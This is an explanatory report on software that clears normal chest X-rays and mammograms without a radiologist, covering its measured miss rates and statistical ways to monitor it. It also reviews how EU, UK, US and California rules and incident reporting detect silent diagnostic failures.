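ChestLink cleared 120 normal X-rays in Copenhagen, 7.8% of the total. Its sensitivity for any abnormality was 99.1%, and the British figures give the same value if every report not classed as normal was abnormal. But a doctor cannot judge from sensitivity alone how far to trust a normal report. In Copenhagen, 10 of the 130 cleared X-rays (7.7%) showed some abnormality. The share was that high partly because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray.

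Only one of the ten was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. One in 130 is 0.8%, but with so few cleared cases the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The British study gives a more precise rate of about 0.15%, or one clinically significant miss in every 650 to 700 cleared X-rays. The National Health Service takes more than 8 million chest X-rays a year, according to AuntMinnie. If ChestLink cleared 12% of those, as it did in the British study, it would miss about 1,450 significant abnormalities a year.

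That estimate includes only abnormalities that a clinician had reported. If the clinician and the software both missed a tumour, the British study counted the X-ray as correctly cleared. The Copenhagen specialists will have found some abnormalities that ordinary reports omit. But they too had only the X-ray, and all three could have missed a tumour hidden behind the heart.

The Copenhagen study also examined the hospitals' own reports, which mentioned 72.3% of the abnormalities and missed 39 of 597 critical ones, whereas the software missed one of 617. Radiologists may have deliberately left out some less serious abnormalities, such as old scars. The software also achieved its result by sending 309 of the 429 normal X-rays to a radiologist, and a person who flagged that many normal images as doubtful would also miss fewer abnormalities.

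A later Danish study tested how much disease software misses as it clears more X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that at the strictest of three settings, the software cleared 24.5% of the X-rays that had no important findings and missed 0.1% of those that did. The next setting cleared about twice as many (47.1%) but missed ten times as many (1%). When the researchers set the software to miss about as many abnormal X-rays as radiologists' reports did, more of its misses than of theirs were critical. Plesner, who led both Danish studies, thought this was probably because radiologists take the patient's condition into account.

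Evidence is more limited for populations in which disease is less common. Oxipit (2022) reported a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8%, cleared 36.4% of normal images and missed nothing critical. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a competing product, qXR, on 522 X-rays from an English hospital trust. Five of the seven authors worked for qXR's maker. Only 64 of the X-rays were abnormal, so even if qXR had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still have been almost 5%.

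### Where software releases normal reports now

The clearest account of routine use is Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, which says that a public clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for people who need a health certificate for work, driving or travel. If the software finds nothing, the person can leave without waiting for a report. The clinic takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, and Oxipit says ChestLink could report 26% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The company's figures imply that about 38,500 of the clinic's X-rays each year are abnormal. The software would wrongly clear about 40 of these at 99.9% sensitivity, or about 350 at the 99.1% measured in Copenhagen.

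Oxipit, the manufacturer of ChestLink, says the software clears about 80% of X-rays from occupational health checks at the Šeškinės clinic in Vilnius, and the examining doctor proceeds without waiting for a radiologist. It also says Lithuanian payment rules still require a radiologist to sign off every report. Release there seems to mean that the doctor acts before the radiologist signs, and it is unclear how carefully anyone looks at the image afterwards.

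Other hospitals have not automated release. Oxipit reports that the university hospital in Leiden found full automation premature because software could not easily take account of a patient's clinical history. The hospital instead shows ChestLink's normal or abnormal result in the radiologist's worklist. Automated release is not yet lawful in the United Kingdom, where a person must sign each report. Sectra (2026), a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and plans to develop ChestLink further.

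Breast screening may be next. In September 2026, Vara announced a class IIb CE certification for software that can report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate allows Vara to sell the software for this use, but each country's screening guidelines determine whether a programme may adopt it. Vara says programmes will not do so "tomorrow".

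### What release removes

During a trial, the software and a radiologist both judge every case, so researchers can count the disagreements. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial with 31,301 women that tested whether screening programmes could leave low-risk mammograms unread. Its paired design compared two processes on the same women, so the researchers could see what radiologists would have found in the images the new process left unread. The new process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%.

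Once a service releases normal results automatically, no human reads the cleared scans. If the British hospitals adopted ChestLink and repeated their study, they would find no disagreements among the cleared X-rays, because there would be no radiologist's report to compare with the software's result. Misses like the 15 significant ones in the original study would still occur, but the data would not show them.

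Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose confidence in calling one normal, and that their remaining work will be harder and more tiring. If this happens, a later comparison with those radiologists would use a different standard from the original trial.

Vara uses a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily performance signals, the share of women recalled for more tests and the share found to have cancer. If a signal goes outside its limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every mammogram. Vara's announcements do not mention re-reading any of the cleared mammograms.

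The cancer detection rate falls when the software misses cancers, but a single site would be slow to detect the change. In PRAIM, a German study of Vara's software in which radiologists remained involved, screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, according to Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?*. At that rate, a site that screens 2,000 women a month would find about 13 cancers. If a fault caused the software to clear one in ten of them, the expected monthly count would fall to 12, but the actual count typically varies by 3 or 4 by chance. The cumulative shortfall would reach two standard errors only after about 30 months, when the site would have missed about 40 cancers.

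Pooling data across sites would help if every site had the same fault. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. At that volume, the same loss would reach two standard errors in about a week, plus the time for biopsies to confirm the cancers. A problem with one hospital's new scanner would still be hidden in the national total.

### Sending some clearable cases to a radiologist

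The most direct replacement is to keep part of the human comparison. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software classes as normal. Before release, a hospital could randomly send some of these X-rays, for example one in 20, to the ordinary worklist without marking them. The radiologist then reads them like any others, and the patient benefits if the software was wrong.

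Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and its AI clears 12,000 of them. Sending 5% of the cleared scans to a radiologist would add 600 readings a year, or about 12 a week, and give up one-twentieth of the saving. At the British rate of 0.15%, the sample would contain about one significant miss a year. If the rate rose tenfold, the sample would contain nine, and staff would notice within months. The hospital would need about 5,300 readings to detect a doubling reliably, by the audit formula used earlier for cervical smears, and collecting them would take almost nine years. Twenty such hospitals could do it in about five months if they pooled their results.

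Diversion also keeps some normal images in radiologists' daily work. Trainees could do some of the readings, as Nash and colleagues propose, although less experienced readers will miss more.

As with smears, a second reading of the same image will miss some of the same findings as the first. Hospital reports in Copenhagen missed 6.5% of critical findings, and the share missed is probably higher among images the software has cleared.

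Some cleared X-rays would still reach a radiologist, because a doctor asked for a review or the patient refused automated reporting. Their results can't replace a random sample, because these patients aren't chosen at random.

### Sampling near the threshold

A service can find more errors per reading by concentrating on images that the software only just cleared, as laboratories with AutoPap re-read the highest-scoring smears. Suppose a service clears 100,000 cases a year and misses disease in 100, and the tenth with the highest risk scores contains 60 of those misses. A random sample of the same size, 10,000 cases, would contain about 10.

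| Group | Cases | Misses | Expected misses in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tenth | 10,000 | 60 | 6 |
| Other nine-tenths | 90,000 | 40 | 0.4 |
| All cleared cases | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |

Reviewing the highest-scoring tenth of cleared cases finds six times as many misses per reading as reviewing a random sample. It can also detect some failures sooner. If misses near the threshold double from 60 to 120, reviewers need about 1,300 readings from that group to detect the change reliably. They would need about 20,000 from a random sample of all cleared cases, because the overall miss rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.16%.

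Reviewing only the highest-scoring tenth of cleared scans cannot detect an increase in confident misses. Suppose the software starts to give very low scores to a type of tumour that was rare in its training data and misses another 100 patients a year. The number of missed patients doubles, but the highest-scoring tenth still contains 60 misses, so more reviews there would not reveal the change. A random sample would detect the doubling after about 8,000 readings, as in the earlier audit example, so the service needs both kinds of sample.

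If the AI gives lower scores to images from a new scanner, cases that used to lie near the threshold will fall into the group that nobody samples.

### A second algorithm

A second program can examine every cleared image at little cost per case and send any it flags as abnormal to a radiologist. The radiologists' workload depends on how often the two programs disagree. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software findings differed from 20.1% of radiologists' reports at one hospital and 24.6% at the other. If a second program disagreed that often with ChestLink's normal reports, radiologists would have to read between a fifth and a quarter of the cleared images.

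A higher alarm threshold reduces that burden. The Šeškinės clinic uses another Oxipit product to compare radiologists' reports with the software's reading, and receives one alert every 30 to 60 days from about 2,700 X-rays a month. So few alerts are easy to handle, but the clinic can't tell from their number how many abnormalities the program fails to flag. The check also requires a radiologist's report, which an X-ray cleared by ChestLink alone would not have.

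Two programs protect patients well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 1% of disease. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one patient with disease in 10,000. If half of each program's misses are tumours that neither can recognise, both will miss at least one in 200, or 50 times as many. Programs from different makers may still share errors, because developers often train them on similar images and on reports by radiologists with similar habits. Two products from one company are even less likely to make independent errors.

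As with the rapid and PCR tests for COVID-19, a sudden rise in disagreement doesn't show which of the two has failed, so a radiologist has to read some of the disputed images.

### Seeded cases with known disease

A service can also insert X-rays with known disease into the stream, as control samples, and check that the software sends them to a radiologist. Staff take images from patients with disease confirmed by CT scan or biopsy, replace the names, and pass the images through the same network connections as new ones. The test should detect a wrong threshold, a faulty update or a link that drops part of the image.

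The main advantage of inserting test images is that every one shows disease. If a hospital inserts 100 a month and the software's sensitivity is 99%, it should clear about one. If sensitivity falls to 90%, it will clear about ten. Staff would see that difference within a month, whereas most readings in a random audit would be of healthy people. Reading the test images takes almost no work, but the hospital needs reliable safeguards to keep the invented patients out of real records and statistics.

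Like any stored test cases, these images cannot show whether a new scanner changes the system's accuracy. *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, a summary published by the Radiological Society of North America, notes that one system's performance varied between scanner models because its training data covered them unequally.

Adding recent X-rays from the new scanner only partly solves the problem. Most recent patients with known disease will be people whose X-rays the software sent to a radiologist, who then found the disease. The same software will send those X-rays to a radiologist again. A useful test needs recent patients whose disease was found another way, and the hospital has to identify them through later scans or a cancer register.

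### Later scans and cancer registers

Linkage means checking what happened to patients after the software cleared them. A hospital can search its records every month for cleared patients who later had a chest CT, and ask a cancer register which of them developed lung cancer. A radiologist then judges whether the tumour was visible on the original X-ray. Unlike the other checks, linkage can find disease that the software, a second program and a radiologist would all miss.

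Linking records requires legal permission, reliable patient identifiers and someone to investigate the matches. Hospital records miss patients who go elsewhere, and doctors order CT scans mainly for people with symptoms. A register covers more people but takes longer to receive and process diagnoses. Neither source includes patients who die or recover before anyone finds the disease.

In breast screening the usual signal is the interval cancer. Suppose a programme clears 100,000 women a year without a radiologist, invites them back after two years, and normally sees 50 interval cancers for each year's group. A fault then doubles that to 100. If diagnoses are spread evenly over the two years, the figures develop like this:

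| Months since the fault began | Extra interval cancers among women cleared so far | Of these, already diagnosed | Normal number diagnosed in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 3 | 25, give or take 5 |
| 12 | 50 | 13 | 50, give or take 7 |
| 18 | 75 | 28 | 75, give or take 9 |
| 24 | 100 | 50 | 100, give or take 10 |

After six months, the excess of interval cancers is smaller than the ordinary variation. It reaches three standard errors after about 17 months. By then the programme has wrongly reassured about 71 extra women, nearly two-thirds of whom are still undiagnosed. The monthly number of interval cancers takes two years to reach its doubled level. Any delay at the register adds to these times.

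According to the RSNA summary, interval cancers also include tumours that nobody could have seen at screening. If these make up half of the normal 50 a year, a doubling of real misses raises the total only to 75, and the excess takes about 27 months to reach three standard errors. Re-reading the original mammograms can separate these tumours from real misses, but it needs the same precautions against hindsight as re-reading old smears.

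### The case for release

Supporters argue that having AI clear normal images would let radiologists reach the abnormal ones sooner. Nash and colleagues expect the British shortage of radiologists to reach 40% by 2028. An X-ray that waits a month for a report does not help a patient with cancer during that month, however carefully someone eventually reads it.

Human reading also fails silently. The Copenhagen reports missed 39 critical findings, and the hospitals learned of them only because researchers re-read the images. Screening programmes spend most of their effort on healthy women, since about 97% of mammograms are normal and two radiologists often read each one. In *Breast Imaging in Focus*, a commentary on a study of partly autonomous screening, the radiologist Bahl (2026) raises the possibility that such a programme could cut reading by nearly two-thirds without missing more cancers,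 and might even find more.

Digital images also make mistakes easier to correct, because hospitals keep X-rays for years, whereas a laboratory may keep blood samples for only a week. A hospital that discovers a fault in its program could run a corrected version on every image cleared since the fault began and have radiologists read those it flags as suspicious. If a radiologist had been overlooking small tumours, colleagues would have to read all of that radiologist's images again.

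### The case against release

Opponents doubt that the gain is large enough. In Copenhagen, ChestLink correctly cleared 7.8% of X-rays. Clearly normal images probably take less time to read than the rest, so a hospital would save less than 7.8% of its reading time, and checks on the cleared cases would use up some of that. The later Danish study found that the number of misses rises quickly as the share of X-rays cleared increases.

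The radiologists' misses in Copenhagen also support having both the software and a radiologist examine every image. The software may detect critical findings that the radiologist overlooks, and a patient would be harmed only when both fail. PRAIM tested software that worked alongside radiologists, so its good results are not direct evidence for clearing mammograms without a radiologist. According to MedTech Dive, the company paid for that study.

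A software fault can affect every hospital using the same version on the same day, while a radiologist's bad habit affects only that radiologist's patients. A fault may also affect some groups more than others. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software was less sensitive in patients from ethnic minorities, a difference that a random sample containing one miss a year could not show. Patients also seem wary. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported its use without a person.

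Much of the disagreement is about how long patients would otherwise wait for a radiologist. A normal report that is wrong once in 700 cases may be better than an X-ray that sits unread for six weeks, but automated release mainly adds risk if a radiologist would have read the image the same afternoon. Neither study shows how patients would fare in either situation, because the researchers compared answers on old images and did not follow patients. Plesner's group asked for larger studies in which hospitals use the software on new patients while radiologists still review the X-rays it clears. This would save no reading time during the study, but it would show how often the software misses disease in the patients a hospital plans to use it for.

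## Legal duties to monitor and what incident reports miss

Re-reading scans that software has cleared costs money and finds few errors in an ordinary year, so many services will do it only if they are required to. Laboratories have had to check their own work for decades, but for medical software the main legal duty to monitor falls on the manufacturer, who rarely learns what happened to the patients.

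### Who has to monitor, and what they have to do

| Rules | Who has to monitor | Main duties once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 15189:2022 | Laboratory | Review the release rules regularly, verify them after changes, run controls and take part in external assessment |
| US laboratory regulations (CLIA) | Laboratory | Run controls, test external samples, compare instruments twice a year, correct wrong reports promptly |
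| EU device regulations | Manufacturer | Collect performance data throughout the product's life, report serious incidents and rising trends |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for medical devices | Manufacturer and hospital | The manufacturer analyses performance data; the hospital monitors use and keeps logs for at least six months |
| Great Britain's device rules, since June 2025 | Manufacturer | Run a surveillance system, report serious incidents and rising trends |
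| US device regulations | Manufacturer, and hospitals in serious cases | Report deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report some malfunctions |

ISO 15189 is a standard, not a law, and it binds laboratories that need or want accreditation. The clause on automated release in its 2022 edition requires, among other things, that laboratories be able to suspend release quickly. American regulations require laboratories to look for results that are inconsistent with the patient's age, sex, diagnosis or other results, or with the usual distribution of patients' results. The requirement to check against this distribution comes close to requiring laboratories to monitor patient averages, but the regulations set no statistic or alarm limit.

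None of these rules sets a general minimum number of released normal results to re-examine. The American 10% rule for cervical smears is an exception, but it covers slides that a person has read.

European law comes closest to addressing silent failure in its rules on trends. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. For laboratory tests, the rules also cover a significant rise in wrong results compared with the manufacturer's stated performance. But manufacturers can count only the errors they learn about.

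The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require hospitals that use high-risk AI systems to follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor how the systems work and report risks. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will not add a new route for reporting missed diagnoses. Its incident reports for medical devices cover only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers harm to health.

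In the United States, the FDA can require a follow-up study of a particular device, but manufacturers have no general duty to measure accuracy after a product goes on sale. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked which measurements, data sources and alarm triggers people already use to monitor AI devices. It noted that developers mostly test these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency said it was not proposing a policy change.

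An emergency physician who has joined an AI company describes the FDA's January 2026 guidance in the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026). The guidance exempts software from device regulation if it lets a doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that acts without a doctor, so makers of automated release systems still have to report incidents.

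### California's laws for 2027

Two California laws on AI in hospitals and clinics take effect on 1 January 2027, and one of them could prohibit some forms of automated release. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* bars hospitals and clinics from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The ban would probably cover a final X-ray report that no doctor has read, although the quoted wording does not mention X-rays. Laboratory release rules may be exempt if fixed rules do not count as AI. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), licensing boards can seek a court order to stop violations that amount to unlicensed practice.

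The other law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), requires hospitals and clinics to "regularly monitor" systems that aid diagnosis or treatment and have a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts". Biased impacts here means worse access, care or outcomes for people because of characteristics such as race or sex. A hospital could comply without measuring how much disease the software misses overall. The law also requires developers to advise hospitals on how to monitor these systems.

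The final text omits two requirements that appeared in earlier drafts. A committee amendment described by the California State Assembly would have required independent audits from 2030, and the version in California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) would have required reports to the state's health department from 2027.

California already requires health plans to periodically review the accuracy and reliability of AI that helps judge whether care is medically necessary, according to Mondaq's *California Limits Health Plan Use Of AI In Utilization Management*. That law has applied since January 2025, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*. SB 503 requires only a check for unequal effects in software that helps interpret a scan, not the accuracy review required for software that helps decide whether to pay for one.

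### Why a missed diagnosis rarely becomes a report

Incident reporting depends on someone noticing harm, suspecting the device, connecting it with a particular patient and taking the time to report it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that American manufacturers must then report to the FDA deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but not malfunctions.

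Suppose a fault causes software to clear 100 extra patients with disease in a year. Doctors diagnose 60 of them by the end of that year. Someone looks at the cleared image again in six of those 60 cases, and the disease was visible in three. If one of those three doctors files a report, 100 missed diagnoses lead to one report. These proportions are illustrative, but cases drop out at every step.

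At that rate of reporting, if missed diagnoses doubled, the service would average two reports a year instead of one. But a service that averages one report a year will get two or more in about a quarter of years by chance, so nobody could tell the failure from an ordinary year by counting reports.

Under American rules, a device malfunctions when it does not meet its specifications or work as intended, but a single case may not reveal such a failure. If a manufacturer states a sensitivity of 99% and a hospital has 1,000 patients with the disease in a year, the software should miss about 10 of them. If its sensitivity falls to 98%, it will miss about 20, but each miss will look just like those expected at 99%. The failure is visible only in the total number of misses, which no single doctor sees.

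Babic and colleagues make the same point about drift and about poor performance in particular groups of patients, neither of which fits well as a malfunction. The FDA's reporting system developed around physical products such as stents and hip implants, where a fault is in one identifiable object. A fall in sensitivity is a property of many results taken together.

Incident reporting works better when results surprise people. The HbA1c bias reached the British regulator because people noticed results that were too high. Falsely normal X-rays would have caused far less surprise.

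### What the American database contains

Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, for 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports linked to a set of 823 FDA-cleared AI devices. Of these reports, 594 (63%) involved two products, one that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Patients can often tell when a glucose reading looks wrong, which may partly explain the large number of reports.

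The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices. Its table contradicts this, because the four largest product categories contain only 82%. The reports are still very concentrated, but a large number of reports does not show that a product is bad. Its manufacturer may be more diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people use each device.

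Many reports lack the details an investigator would need:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the counts in the paper give 65%. The missing locations matter most for a silent failure. Investigators found the Wolverhampton laboratory by sorting conflicting COVID-19 results by place and laboratory. Without locations, nobody could use these reports to find a hospital whose new scanner had made the software less accurate.

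About 91% of the reports described malfunctions and 9% injuries. Only two described deaths, and both indicated that the device had not caused the death. One report shows how a hospital might discover that a result was falsely reassuring. A patient had a negative result from HeartFlow Analysis, a test for heart disease, in January 2019 and later needed a CT scan because of serious chest pain. If the patient had moved away or stayed well for several years, the hospital might have had no reason to question the result.

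A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence of safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for mentions of 903 AI devices.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one report or notice | 77 | 21 (27%) |
| No report or notice | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

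Devices with a report or notice were ten times as likely to have been recalled, so the two sources contain useful signals. Some of that association may be circular, because manufacturers issue safety notices when they take corrective action, including recalls. More than half of the recalled devices had no entry in either source. The researchers searched by product and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some entries.

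An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern. In it, 5.2% of AI devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Radiology Business' *Fewer than 30% of FDA-cleared AI devices share key safety, adverse event* gives the total as 691 devices, so about 36 had reports and 40 had recalls. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI, which may be because the AI devices were safer or because their errors were harder to notice.

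Researchers have trouble finding the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes having to screen many of them by hand because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI. Reports can also arrive late. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, describes a study of the MAUDE database in which nearly 30% of reports for all kinds of device were late or lacked dates. More than 95% of reports to MAUDE come from manufacturers, who depend on users to tell them that something went wrong.

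### Where the 9% figure comes from

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) examined public summaries for 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. It found a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale for 62 of them (9.0%). Dolin and colleagues use this figure to claim that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after release, a claim that is easy to misread.

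A manufacturer can track complaints, software errors and customers' results without describing this in a public approval summary or calling it a prospective study, so the share with some kind of plan could be much higher than 9%. A written plan also does not show that anyone carried it out, or that it could detect missed disease. The figure is good evidence that the public can rarely see how a manufacturer intends to check its product, but it does not measure how many products go unmonitored.

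### Manufacturer or hospital

In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor and co-author of the MAUDE study, explains that oversight in the United States has been mostly internal. He says each hospital system validates and monitors AI in its own way, and some cannot afford to do it. Dolin and colleagues describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, with clinicians checking average performance. Neither source gives the share of hospitals that re-examine negative results.

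In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued recommendations on medical AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The recommendations leave most of the work to individual hospitals. Cohen and his colleagues called them a good start but wanted changes to reduce the burden, particularly for small hospital systems.

There is a good argument for local monitoring. Cohen points out that the performance of medical AI depends on how a hospital implements it, so the same product can perform differently at different hospitals. Only the hospital can readily connect a cleared X-ray with a later CT scan or biopsy. But if a hospital clears 12,000 X-rays a year and the software misses something significant in 0.15% of them, the hospital has about 18 such misses to find.

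If its contracts and privacy law allow, the manufacturer can compare software versions, scanner models and the share of cleared images across hundreds of sites. It can see that one hospital's share jumped on the day of an update, but without diagnoses it cannot tell whether the software became less sensitive or the hospital began to see healthier patients. The manufacturer has a commercial reason to prefer the second explanation, and a hospital may be reluctant to look for errors that could lead to claims against it.

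Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, read California's new laws as making hospitals and clinics answerable for AI alongside its developers. Another bill, AB 2575, would have stopped developers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was the real cause of harm, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). The governor vetoed it, partly because he thought the state's labour commissioner lacked the expertise to judge clinical standards. Blaming the clinician would make little sense under automated release, because no clinician sees the case in time to override the software.

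Smaller practices may be able to do more monitoring than one would expect from their budgets. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described one method to Hall (2026) in an interview for *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. A language model extracts the findings from radiologists' reports and compares them with the AI's output. Radiologists then review a sample of the agreements and disagreements to estimate performance across all the cases. But the method needs a radiologist's report for every case, so a service with automated release could use it only for images it still sends to a radiologist.

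### Shared registries and independent auditors

Ren and colleagues recommend a unified surveillance framework that combines different sources of safety information. A framework that only merged existing incident reports would still miss errors that nobody had noticed. A registry of audit results could reveal some of them.

Suppose 100 hospitals each re-read 50 randomly chosen cleared X-rays a month and send the results to a registry, along with the software version and scanner model. The registry would receive 5,000 readings a month. If the normal miss rate is 0.15%, it could reliably detect a doubling of that rate across all hospitals in about a month.

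A fault confined to one scanner model would take longer to find. If ten of the hospitals use that model, they contribute 500 readings a month, and detecting a doubling of the miss rate takes almost 11 months. A tenfold rise would produce seven or eight misses in the first month instead of the usual one or none. Incident reports do not give the total number of readings from each scanner model, so the registry could detect these increases only if hospitals recorded the model for every reading, including those that found nothing wrong.

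A registry also needs someone other than the manufacturer to check the data. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two further laws that the governor signed in September 2026. The laws create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors, but are not specific to health care. The audits assess whether a system complies with state law. An auditor who checked a hospital's software against SB 503 would look for unequal effects on protected groups and could pass a system that had begun to miss more cancers in every group.
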